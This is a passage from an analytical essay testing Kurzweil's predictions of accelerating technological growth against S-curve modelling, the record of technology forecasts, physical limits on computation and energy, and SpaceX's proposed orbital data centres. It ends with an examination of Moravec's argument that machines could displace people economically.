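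He was also mistaken about where the better algorithms would come from. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) predicted that scientists would work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years, and that engineers would then run those principles on faster computers. He allowed that useful algorithms might come from elsewhere, but he treated brain scanning as the guarantee of getting them. Twenty years later, scientists have not worked out how most of those regions operate. The leading AI systems learned their abilities from huge amounts of text and other data, with little help from brain scans.

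A prediction can come true for an unrelated reason. Kurzweil expected most teaching to take place at a distance by 2019. That hadn't happened by then, but it did in much of the world in 2020 because a pandemic closed the schools.

A successful forecast supports the theory behind it only if other theories would have predicted something else. Someone who expected large budgets and better algorithms could have predicted capable AI in the 2020s without having any opinion about accelerating returns. If AI reaches human level in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date, but a correct date alone will not confirm his law of accelerating returns.

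### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has argued for twenty years that Kurzweil mistakes the start of an S-curve for an exponential. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t0)))

Here M is the ceiling, t0 is the date when growth is half complete, and a is the early growth rate. Long before t0, the curve is almost exponential. If E is the value of that exponential at a given time, the S-curve's value is E / (1 + E/M), so the ceiling has hardly any effect while E is much smaller than M.

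Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double every two years. One has no ceiling, another has a ceiling of a million, and the third has a ceiling of a thousand.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,800 | 31,700 | 970 |
| 40 | 1,050,000 | 512,000 | 999 |

After ten years and five doublings, the curves differ by at most about 3%. Estimates of the speed of a single old computer can differ by a factor of three, so a historian of computing could not tell the curves apart. Thirty years later, one curve is a thousand times higher than another.

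Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated when an S-curve should become visibly different from an exponential. When the S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, the exponential is 11% higher. At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which he thinks most people would notice. By then the quantity can grow only about sevenfold more, or slightly less than three doublings, so even forecasters with good data would have little warning of the ceiling.

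Modis went further and argued that the ceilings were close. He reasoned that a trend starts to seriously affect society at about a tenth of its final level, so anything that already seems explosive has at most about a 14-fold increase left. His own examples show that this reasoning is unreliable. He thought internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72% of the population and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union, but around nine in ten people in both places now use it. He also estimated the number of transistors on a chip had reached about an eighth of its ceiling. Intel's Poulson processor, which he cited in support, had 3.1 billion transistors. Ten years later, Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion, about 26 times as many.

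Modis and Kurzweil agree that growth must eventually level off, but they disagree about how high the limit is. Neither can determine the limit from the early part of a growth curve, and physics is a better guide to it.

### How forecast errors grow with time

A forecaster can still ask how far past trends have strayed from their earlier course. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. They modelled each one as a random walk with drift:

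y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In this equation y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with a typical size K. If n were always zero, the cost would follow Moore's law exactly. The model is a random walk, so each year starts from where the last one ended and the shocks accumulate, whereas in an ordinary trend-line model the cost returns to the line after a bad year.

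If a forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is approximately:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from the forecaster's imperfect knowledge of the drift, or yearly rate of change. A small error in that rate matters little at first but adds up every year. The two terms are equal when τ, the number of years forecast, equals m, the number of years of past data. If a forecast extends further ahead than the data extend back, uncertainty about the true trend is the larger source of error.

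Farmer and Lafond tested this by taking each past date in turn and forecasting the years that followed. They made 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. The errors grew much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because a good or bad year tends to follow another of the same kind, so they adjusted the model for this. Progress was also slightly slower than forecast at the longer horizons.

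The transistor data cover 38 years, in which the cost fell by about 39% a year and K was 0.24. With these numbers, the adjusted formula gives the following ranges.

| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | 95% range | The same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150-fold | 15-fold to 1,500-fold | about 5 either way |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 600-fold to 800,000-fold | about 7 either way |
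| 100 | 5 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^27 | about 25 either way |

The ten-year forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the hundred-year forecast by a factor of about 300,000. The last column looks more encouraging for Kurzweil, since an error of 25 years in a century would leave his broad conclusion intact. But all these ranges assume that the drift never changes, which nobody has tested over a hundred years. The longest record in the collection, for American milk, covers 79 years, and most cover 15 or 20. Farmer and Lafond note that computing's faster-than-exponential history suggests that Moore's law may hold only over spans of 50 years or less.

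Transistors show what happens when the drift changes. One view in the trade press is that their cost has hardly fallen since the 28-nanometre chips of the early 2010s. A ten-year forecast made then from these figures would have predicted at least a 15-fold fall, so if that view is right, the true result lies far outside the forecast range. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but found that breaks were too small and too rare to ruin their forecasts on average. Over a century, however, each technology's trend has many more chances to break.

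Their choice of technologies also makes trends look somewhat more dependable than they are. They started with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 would not have known to leave out nuclear power. American experts underestimated its cost by a factor of about three for several decades.

Some forecasters prefer Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units produced instead of to the date, but this does little to reduce these errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

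### The chart of accelerating milestones

For longer periods, Kurzweil relies on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It starts with the origin of life and includes later events such as the first mammals, the use of fire and the printing press. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

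Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended it and found that the singularity should already be "right on our doorstep", not 40 years away. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay for his online book The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that the singularity always appears to be happening now on a chart like this. He wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

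Kelly's point depends on who chooses the events. If the milestones fell exactly 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2000, someone drawing the chart in 1800 would find none in the previous 800 years, and the line would break off. That person could extend the straight line to 1800 only by adding milestones from their own recent past. People tend to do this because recent events seem important and older ones fade from memory, so the chart may partly reflect how people remember history.

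In his 2006 response, Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line when time is on an ordinary scale and only the other quantity is logarithmic, but must still check that some technology can sustain the growth. He said that the milestone chart shows only that change has accelerated. He agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and has no special point, but replied that its effects do have one. A few thousand scientists noticed when the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000, whereas its growth from 10 million to 20 million changed society.

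This is a good answer to Kelly, but it gives up the chart as evidence for any date.

Modis (2006) made a more damaging complaint in *The Singularity Myth*, because he had collected the lists of milestones himself, for two of his own articles. Only one list, by the astronomer Carl Sagan, covered the whole period with dates. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied another without dates, so Modis added them. A third consisted of Modis's own guesses, and he admitted that the other lists had heavily influenced both these guesses and the dates he added to Boyer's list. Another list came from a biology professor's homework assignment. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth set, which was the average of 13 of the others, and presented all 15 as independent sources.

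Modis fitted two curves to the averaged milestones, the last of which was the internet in 1995. In the first, the gap between milestones shrinks by a constant factor, roughly halving each time. According to Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, this curve predicted further milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. Extended further, it would place infinitely many milestones before about 2022. The second curve was S-shaped and put the next milestone around 2033.

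In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis concluded that a milestone had arrived after all in 2023, when AI began to affect society. That is 15 years later than the first curve predicted and ten years earlier than the second. He refitted the S-curve with a new set of milestones, including 25 that ChatGPT suggested and he edited, and now expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. He also assumes that all the main milestones are equally important, because otherwise the gaps between them would not measure anything. A supporter of Kurzweil could count the smartphone as the milestone for 2008, and no rule would exclude this.

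The milestones may fit a curve extremely well without being much help in predicting the future. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* finds that a very simple function describes Kurzweil's series almost perfectly and becomes infinite around 2029. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives a date of about 2027. The paper also notes that the function closely resembles one that Heinz von Foerster published in 1960 for world population growth.

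Von Foerster's curve matched about two thousand years of population estimates and reached infinity on 13 November 2026. According to *1960* in Slate Star Codex Abridged, the population began to fall below the curve in 1961, the year after he published it, as couples chose to have fewer children. Despite its close fit to past estimates, his formula gave about 27 billion people for 2020, when the real number was under 8 billion.

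### Forecasts more than twenty years ahead

Researchers have little evidence on how well people forecast over several decades. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed it in 2019 and concluded that nobody knows how feasible such forecasts are. Most old forecasts were too vague to grade, and few came with probabilities. In 2023 Philip Tetlock and colleagues published one of the rare exceptions, a study of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Borders and the list of nuclear powers seldom change, so they are probably easier to forecast than a technology that improves every year.

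Forecasts of full automation have also failed. The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* cites a 1966 prediction by *Time* magazine that by 2000 machines would do so much that nobody in America would need to work for a living. *Time* estimated that people without jobs would receive $30,000 to $40,000 a year, in 1966 dollars.

AI researchers disagree widely about the date, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance only by 2116. The two answers should be close, since occupations consist of tasks, but they are 69 years apart. A similar survey a year earlier had produced dates of 2060 and 2164, so the second date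 moved 48 years earlier after one more year of progress in AI.

These researchers have done reasonably well over short periods. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared an earlier survey of 352 experts with events six years later, and at first the forecasts seemed about right overall. They did much worse on a question that seemed to be about the distant future. Todd reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of those seven, on the equations of fluid flow.

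An error of 28 years in a forecast less than two years old means that the median of 2116 for full automation deserves little weight as a date. It does not mean that full automation will also come early, because a mathematical proof is easier to check than most work. The ranges that people attach to such forecasts are also unreliable. Carlini, in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answers to questions about AI. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened.

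## What physics allows over the coming centuries

Physicists can calculate how much computing a given amount of energy, matter or space could ever support, which gives limits that growth curves cannot show. The room for growth depends heavily on which of these resources runs short. At the recent pace, silicon chips may have about twenty years of improvement in energy efficiency left, while the limit based on everything one civilisation could ever collect from the universe would allow centuries of doubling.

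### The least heat a computer can give off

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit can release:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

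The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* why erasing a bit produces heat. The laws of motion never lose information, so the present state of a closed system fixes its past. When a computer resets a bit to 0, its memory no longer records whether the bit was a 0 or a 1. That information ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

Present chips use far more energy than this. The figures below come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). CMOS is the standard type of silicon circuit.

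| Step in a present-day chip | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10^-13 | about 50 million |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 6 × 10^-13 | about 200 million |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10^-12 | about 1.7 billion |

An arithmetic operation erases many bits, so its multiple in the table overstates the waste. Moving a single bit across the chip still takes more energy than the arithmetic does. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) puts the typical excess at around 10^8 and attributes it to the need for reliability and speed.

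A factor of 10^8 is about 27 doublings. From 1946 to 2009, the number of computations per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calculated that at this pace, chips would reach the Landauer limit in 15 to 60 years, depending on how many bits a chip actually erases. But the doubling time since 2000 has been closer to 2.7 years, and at that rate 27 doublings would take about 72 years.

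### How much silicon can still improve

Ordinary silicon will probably stop improving long before it reaches the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues estimated how far it can go by adding up the energy that transistors and wires use in one operation:

energy = n × Q + n × c × L × V²

In this formula, n is the number of transistors that switch during the operation, and Q is the heat from each switch. In the second term, which covers the wires, c is the capacitance per metre (how much charge each metre of wire holds at a given voltage), L is the length of wire per transistor, and V is the voltage.

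Each quantity has a practical minimum. A transistor operating at the Landauer limit would flip at random, so reliable ones need roughly 10 to 100 times as much energy. Multiplying two four-bit numbers switches at least about 30 transistors. The capacitance of a metre of wire has barely changed since 2007, because it hardly depends on the wire's thickness. Lowering the voltage saves the most energy, because energy use falls with the square of the voltage, but Ho and colleagues doubt that complex circuits would work below about 0.1 volts.

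The central estimate of silicon's maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years from 2023, it would reach the lower figure in about 2037, the central estimate in about 2044 and the higher figure in about 2050.

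These figures exclude computers that use light, carbon nanotubes or circuits that avoid erasing bits, any of which could in principle become the next paradigm in Kurzweil's sense.

Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. Running an H100 chip for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Ho and colleagues compare this with the chip's 2023 price of about $30,000, so electricity is still a minor cost. It would become the main cost if chips got much cheaper but no more energy-efficient.

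Under Kurzweil's formula, a machine capable of 2 × 10^26 calculations per second would cost $1,000 in 2049. If it were built from silicon at the estimated limit of energy efficiency and did only four-bit operations, it would draw about 43 gigawatts, and five years of electricity would cost about $190 billion at today's price. Even a machine that erased just one bit per operation, exactly at the Landauer limit, would draw 570 kilowatts and use $2.5 million of electricity over the same period. Kurzweil's later dates therefore depend on either almost free energy or computers that seldom erase information.

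### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that erase information. An AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. If it returns 0, the input could have been any of three pairs, so the gate has erased information and the limit applies. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can always work out its input from its output, and the limit doesn't apply.

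In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation using only steps that can run backwards. One way is to replace AND with the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The gate leaves the first two bits alone and flips the third only if both of them are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and the machine can undo the step because it still has both inputs.

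Landauer had objected that such a machine would fill its memory with leftover bits. Bennett solved this by copying out the answer and then running the calculation in reverse, which returns the leftover bits to their starting values without erasing them.

In principle, reversible computing removes the lower limit on the energy a computation needs, but noise means that some energy is still required. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed an ideal reversible computer in which hard balls collide on a frictionless table. Earley cites Bennett's calculation that turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars, acting through gravity, would scramble the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. A computer can correct such errors, but correcting them involves erasing information, which takes energy.

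A practical reversible computer can still reduce its heat per step by working more slowly. Earley calculated how much faster this lets a large machine run when all its heat has to leave through the outer surface. An ordinary computer of radius R can sustain a total speed proportional to R², however much hardware is inside. For the best possible reversible computer, the total speed is proportional to R^(5/2). If both machines become 100 times wider, the ordinary one gets 10,000 times faster and the reversible one 100,000 times faster. The reversible machine now contains a million times as much hardware, so each part runs at a tenth of its former speed.

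Reversible computing saves energy but needs extra hardware, so it makes most sense if chips become very cheap and electricity does not. According to Lloyd, engineers had already built reversible circuits with much lower losses by 2000. Ho and colleagues left the approach out of their estimate because chipmakers would have to redesign their devices substantially. It could raise the limit on efficiency gains far beyond 200-fold, but nobody can yet say when.

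### The limit for one kilogram of matter

Lloyd also worked out how fast any computer could possibly run, whatever its design. A logical operation has to change something, such as an electron's state, into a clearly distinguishable state. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for that change. For a system with average energy E, as Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved, it is:

t = π × ħ / (2E)

The reduced Planck constant, ħ, is 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The greatest possible number of operations per second is one divided by this time:

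operations per second = 2E / (π × ħ)

Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total speed, because each processor gets less energy and runs more slowly. A kilogram of matter contains E = mc² = 9.0 × 10^16 joules, so a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

An H100 card weighs roughly a kilogram and performs about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second. Reaching Lloyd's limit from there would take about 119 doublings, or some 240 years at two years each. Lloyd counts simple logical steps, and a sixteen-bit operation consists of perhaps a thousand of them, so using his units would remove about ten doublings. Lloyd made a similar calculation for the laptops of 2000 and got 250 years, but he thought it highly unlikely that Moore's law would last that long.

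No engineer could expect to build this machine. Using all the energy in a kilogram of matter means turning it into radiation at about a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares the computer's memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would require 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output.

He also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary solid matter could perform about 10^40 operations per second if each atomic nucleus stored one bit and the bits changed as fast as normal electrical forces allow. That is 83 doublings from an H100, which would take 166 years at two years per doubling. This limit is probably out of reach as well, although a computer near it would not explode.

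Kurzweil's formula passes these figures much sooner. It gives 10^40 calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2075 and reaches Lloyd's limit for a kilogram in about 2090. By 2100, the formula would require a $1,000 computer to contain at least 40,000 tonnes of matter, even if all of it worked at Lloyd's limit. This result is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's concession that the limits of matter and energy will become an issue "within a couple of centuries", but not during this one. A constant doubling time of two years fits the concession well, since it reaches Lloyd's two limits in 166 and 240 years, but it leaves out the acceleration that produces his dates.

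### Sunlight and waste heat

Computers on Earth will reach limits on their total energy use much earlier. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full power, including their servers, networking and cooling. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that the power requirements of data centres have been doubling roughly every year. The record power requirement for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI.

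The table shows where a doubling every year would lead.

| Doublings | Year | Power in gigawatts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2025 | 30 | New York State's peak demand |
| 7 | 2032 | 3,800 | The world's present electricity generation |
| 10 | 2035 | 31,000 | More than all the energy people now use |
| 15 | 2040 | 980,000 | 0.8% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs |
| 22 | 2047 | 130 million | All the sunlight that Earth absorbs |

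Clouds, ice and land reflect about 30% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Counting the reflected light adds only half a doubling, so AI's power use would equal all the sunlight reaching the planet after about 22 doublings from 2025.

This will not happen by 2047. Annual doubling would require the whole world's electricity by 2032, and utilities and factories cannot build power stations that fast. The calculation shows that the present rate of growth must slow within about ten years, however much money companies have.

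Waste heat would become a problem before sunlight ran out. A computer turns practically all of its electricity into heat. In a modern data centre, as Ostrovsky describes, liquid flowing through metal plates on the servers absorbs this heat and passes it to water, which releases it outdoors. The heat can then leave the planet only by radiating into space.

A warmer body radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If computers add a fraction f to the heat that Earth absorbs from the Sun, the temperature has to rise until outgoing radiation matches the new total:

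new temperature = old temperature × (1 + f)^(1/4)

Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. Extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, and probably by two or three times as much once water vapour and melting ice amplified the warming. Extra heat equal to all the sunlight Earth absorbs would raise the average to about 70 °C, even without amplification.

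Solar panels use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so computers running on them add little heat, but their power is limited by the sunlight that reaches Earth. Nuclear fission, fusion and power beamed down from orbit would avoid that limit, but all the energy they supply would be extra heat. For a civilisation that wants to use much more than about 1% of Earth's sunlight for computing, the obvious solution is to put the computers off Earth.

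### A million computers in orbit

SpaceX has proposed a network of up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Elon Musk described the plan in a memo that the company published when it bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. According to SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI*, Musk called space-based AI "obviously the only way to scale" in the long term. He noted that even a millionth of the Sun's energy is over a million times what civilisation uses now.

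The comparison is correct, and even conservative, since the real factor is nearly 20 million. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so nobody could use that much on the planet's surface. The memo has a weaker case for its near-term claim that power on the ground could not meet AI's demand without hardship for communities and the environment. Ostrovsky thinks that the United States will probably manage to increase its power supply, and notes that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. The warning about hardship does have some support, because nitrogen dioxide pollution in nearby parts of Memphis rose sharply after xAI installed those turbines.

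Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space based data centers* gives the memo's main figures. Each tonne of satellite would supply 100 kilowatts of computing, and SpaceX would add 100 gigawatts a year, with a possible path to 1,000. Adding 100 gigawatts a year means launching a million tonnes a year. Musk has said that SpaceX's Starship rocket will eventually carry 200 tonnes and fly every hour. At that capacity, it would have to take off every hour and three quarters. Mogensen pointed out in February, in *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*, that Starship was behind schedule and largely unproven at putting satellites into orbit, and that SpaceX had revealed few details of the design.

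The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's million-satellite network, now called Starmind, on November 25, 2026. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the network by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The first deadline is very easy to meet, but the later ones are harder because SpaceX would have to launch about 2,600 satellites a week between 2035 and 2038. Universe Today reports that SpaceX's factory makes about 70 Starlink satellites a week. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the new satellites will be 70 to 75 metres long.

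Cooling is the most common technical objection. Smith notes that orbital data centres need no water. But even though space is cold, a satellite can only radiate its heat, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away. *xAI Blasts Off*, a newsletter article, cites an Associated Press report that getting rid of so much heat would require novel technology.

That probably overstates the difficulty, because spacecraft have used radiators for decades. A flat panel at 57 °C that radiates from both sides sheds about 1.2 kilowatts per square metre, so 100 kilowatts of computing needs around 80 square metres of radiator. The solar panels to power it would cover roughly another 270. SpaceX plans to fit all this into one tonne, which allows less than three kilograms per square metre even if the chips and everything else weigh nothing. A structure this light is physically possible, but it would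 be very hard to build.

Cost is a stronger objection. Free sunlight saves money on electricity, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, one kilowatt for five years costs about $4,400 on the ground. By the memo's figures, a kilowatt in orbit needs ten kilograms of satellite. If electricity were the only saving, launching the satellite and building its panels and radiators would have to cost less than about $440 per kilogram. At SpaceX's list prices, a Falcon 9 launch alone costs several thousand dollars per kilogram. Starship might cut this more than tenfold, and an orbital data centre also saves on land and grid connections, but broken servers are hard to repair in orbit.

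The plan also has drawbacks for other people. The Secure World Foundation, which studies how to keep space usable, asked for a review of the effects of so many launches and of satellites burning up in the atmosphere. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. The FCC replied that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

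Musk called Starmind a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization". The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the energy they use, and a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star. If each of the million satellites supplied 100 kilowatts, the network would produce 100 gigawatts. That output would have to double about 52 times to match the Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The network could relieve a shortage of electricity on the ground, but it would bring people hardly any closer to Type II.

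### A bound for the reachable universe

The largest estimate comes from *Universal Limits on Computation*, in which the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman asked how much information a civilisation could process in the whole future of the universe. They found that the accelerating expansion of space makes that amount finite.

Physicists attribute the accelerating expansion of the universe to dark energy. In the simplest theory, the density of dark energy never changes, and distant galaxies recede ever faster. Anything now more than about 14 billion light-years away would then be out of reach forever, even for a signal travelling at the speed of light.

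Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilisation that sends self-copying machines outwards at almost the speed of light. The machines turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. A machine that goes more than halfway to the 14-billion-light-year horizon can never send anything back, so only one eighth of the volume is useful. The expansion of the universe also stretches the returning light, which loses seven eighths of its energy on average. The civilisation can therefore collect at most about one sixty-fourth of the energy in the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Correcting for the matter that still slows the expansion today would roughly double this figure, but their bound uses the uncorrected one.

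In a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, empty space has a temperature of about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, and a computer can stay colder than that only by using energy. At this temperature, the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is 2.6 × 10^-53 joules. The energy collected is therefore enough to erase up to 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation. They do not show the calculation, but their total of 1.35 × 10^120 bits is about 399 doublings of a single bit, which would take 599 years at 18 months each. A more realistic starting point is the AI chips running in March 2026, which could already perform about 10^30 operations a year. If each operation counts as one bit, as Krauss and Starkman assume, computers starting from that level would use up that total after about 298 doublings.

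| Doubling time | Years from one bit | Years from the AI chips of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 299 | 224 |
| 18 months | 599 | 447 |
| 2 years | 798 | 595 |
| 3 years | 1,197 | 891 |

The doubling time matters far more than the exact size of the bound. A bound a million times higher would allow only 20 more doublings, or 30 more years of growth if each doubling takes 18 months.

None of these dates is realistic, because collecting the energy would take billions of years. A civilisation that doubles its computing every 18 months would run short of nearby matter much earlier. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, calculated what a single planetary system could provide. If a civilisation converted the whole system, including its star, into energy, it could process about 7 × 10^69 bits at the present temperature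 of space, 2.7 kelvin. (The cost of a bit falls as the universe cools, so a patient civilisation might prefer to wait.)

Even at the speed of light, machines that leave Earth now could reach only about 200,000 stars in the next 220 years. Those stars could supply enough energy to process roughly 10^75 bits, about as many as computing would need by then if it doubled every 18 months from its 2026 level. The speed of light therefore shortens Krauss and Starkman's 600-year limit on computing growth to about 220 years, unless reversible computers reduce the energy needed for each bit.

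After that, growth cannot be exponential, because the volume within reach increases with the cube of time and each doubling takes longer than the last. Machines that already fill a sphere 100 light-years in radius would need at least 26 years to double that volume.

Recent observations cast some doubt on the assumption that dark energy is constant. In March 2025 the DESI team, which used a telescope to survey about 14 million galaxies and quasars, reported signs that it is weakening. Combined with other data, the result differed from constant dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of exploding stars the team included. Physicists usually require five to claim a discovery.

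If dark energy keeps weakening and the acceleration eventually stops, the permanent horizon disappears, and the temperature of empty space can keep falling. The figure of 1.35 × 10^120 would then be too low, and there might be no finite total. If dark energy grows stronger instead, Krauss and Starkman find that the bound becomes much tighter. In either case, the speed of light would still end the exponential growth described by Moore's law within a few centuries.

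### How far the limits are above the brain

These limits rule out endless exponential growth, so Kurzweil's formula cannot serve as a guide to the late twenty-first century. Machines could still overtake brains within these limits, because that takes far less growth.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10^15 operations per second, as Carlsmith estimates, it performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about 17 times as many as an H100 doing eight-bit arithmetic. At the limit Ho and colleagues estimate, silicon would perform about 1.2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per joule. That would make it over 20 times as efficient as the brain by Carlsmith's estimate, and about as efficient by Kurzweil's.

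If such chips ran on a tenth of the world's present electricity, they would perform about 50 times as many operations per second as all human brains together by Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, and two to three times as many by Kurzweil's much higher estimate. These figures leave out cooling and other overheads. This would not require reversible computers, satellites or a new source of energy.

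The computing power of the world's AI chips would have to double about 8 more times from its March 2026 level to match that of all human brains by Carlsmith's estimate, and about 12 times by Kurzweil's. Silicon at its estimated limit, with a power supply equal to 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, would allow about 25 doublings. Machines could therefore overtake people in computing power even if Moore's law must end. They would fall short only if growth stopped within the next dozen doublings, and the physical limits on energy and matter give no reason to expect that.

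## Whether more machine computation means replacement of people

The laws of physics allow machines to do nearly all the computing on Earth. But computers already do nearly all of the world's arithmetic, and people did not lose control of their affairs as a result. To show that machines will replace people, meaning that biological minds will disappear or lose any real influence, requires a further argument about resources, work or power.

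### Competition for land, energy and matter

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes an argument from ecology in Moravec's book *Robot*. When the isthmus of Panama joined the two American continents, placental mammals from the north took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials. In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, superior robots would do the same to people. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, pushing prices beyond what people could pay, even if no robot wished anyone harm.

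The fossils support this comparison less than Moravec thought. Many of South America's marsupial-like predators seem to have died out before northern cats and dogs arrived, and more than a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas. Horses are a closer match. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and trucks did the same work more cheaply.

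Moravec's mechanism also requires machines to use a lot of the resources people need to live. A hectare of American wheat sells for less than $1,000 a year, while a hectare of solar panels in a sunny state can produce perhaps $25,000 worth of electricity a year, before costs. Data centres could therefore outbid wheat farmers for land today, but they need very little of it. About 3,000 square kilometres of panels could power all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Producing a thousand times as much power would take about 3 million square kilometres, nearly a fifth of the area of the world's cropland, though many of the panels could go in deserts.

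Unlike horses, people can vote and own land, and Moravec thought this would protect them for a while. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he expected robots to take over farming and manufacturing while people mostly worked to amuse one another. Robots would not buy amusements, so money would accumulate with the owners of the robot companies. The majority would then vote to tax those companies and give everyone a pension, by lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Robots would have no vote, and engineers would build them to obey the law. Law-abiding companies would act together against any company that broke it.

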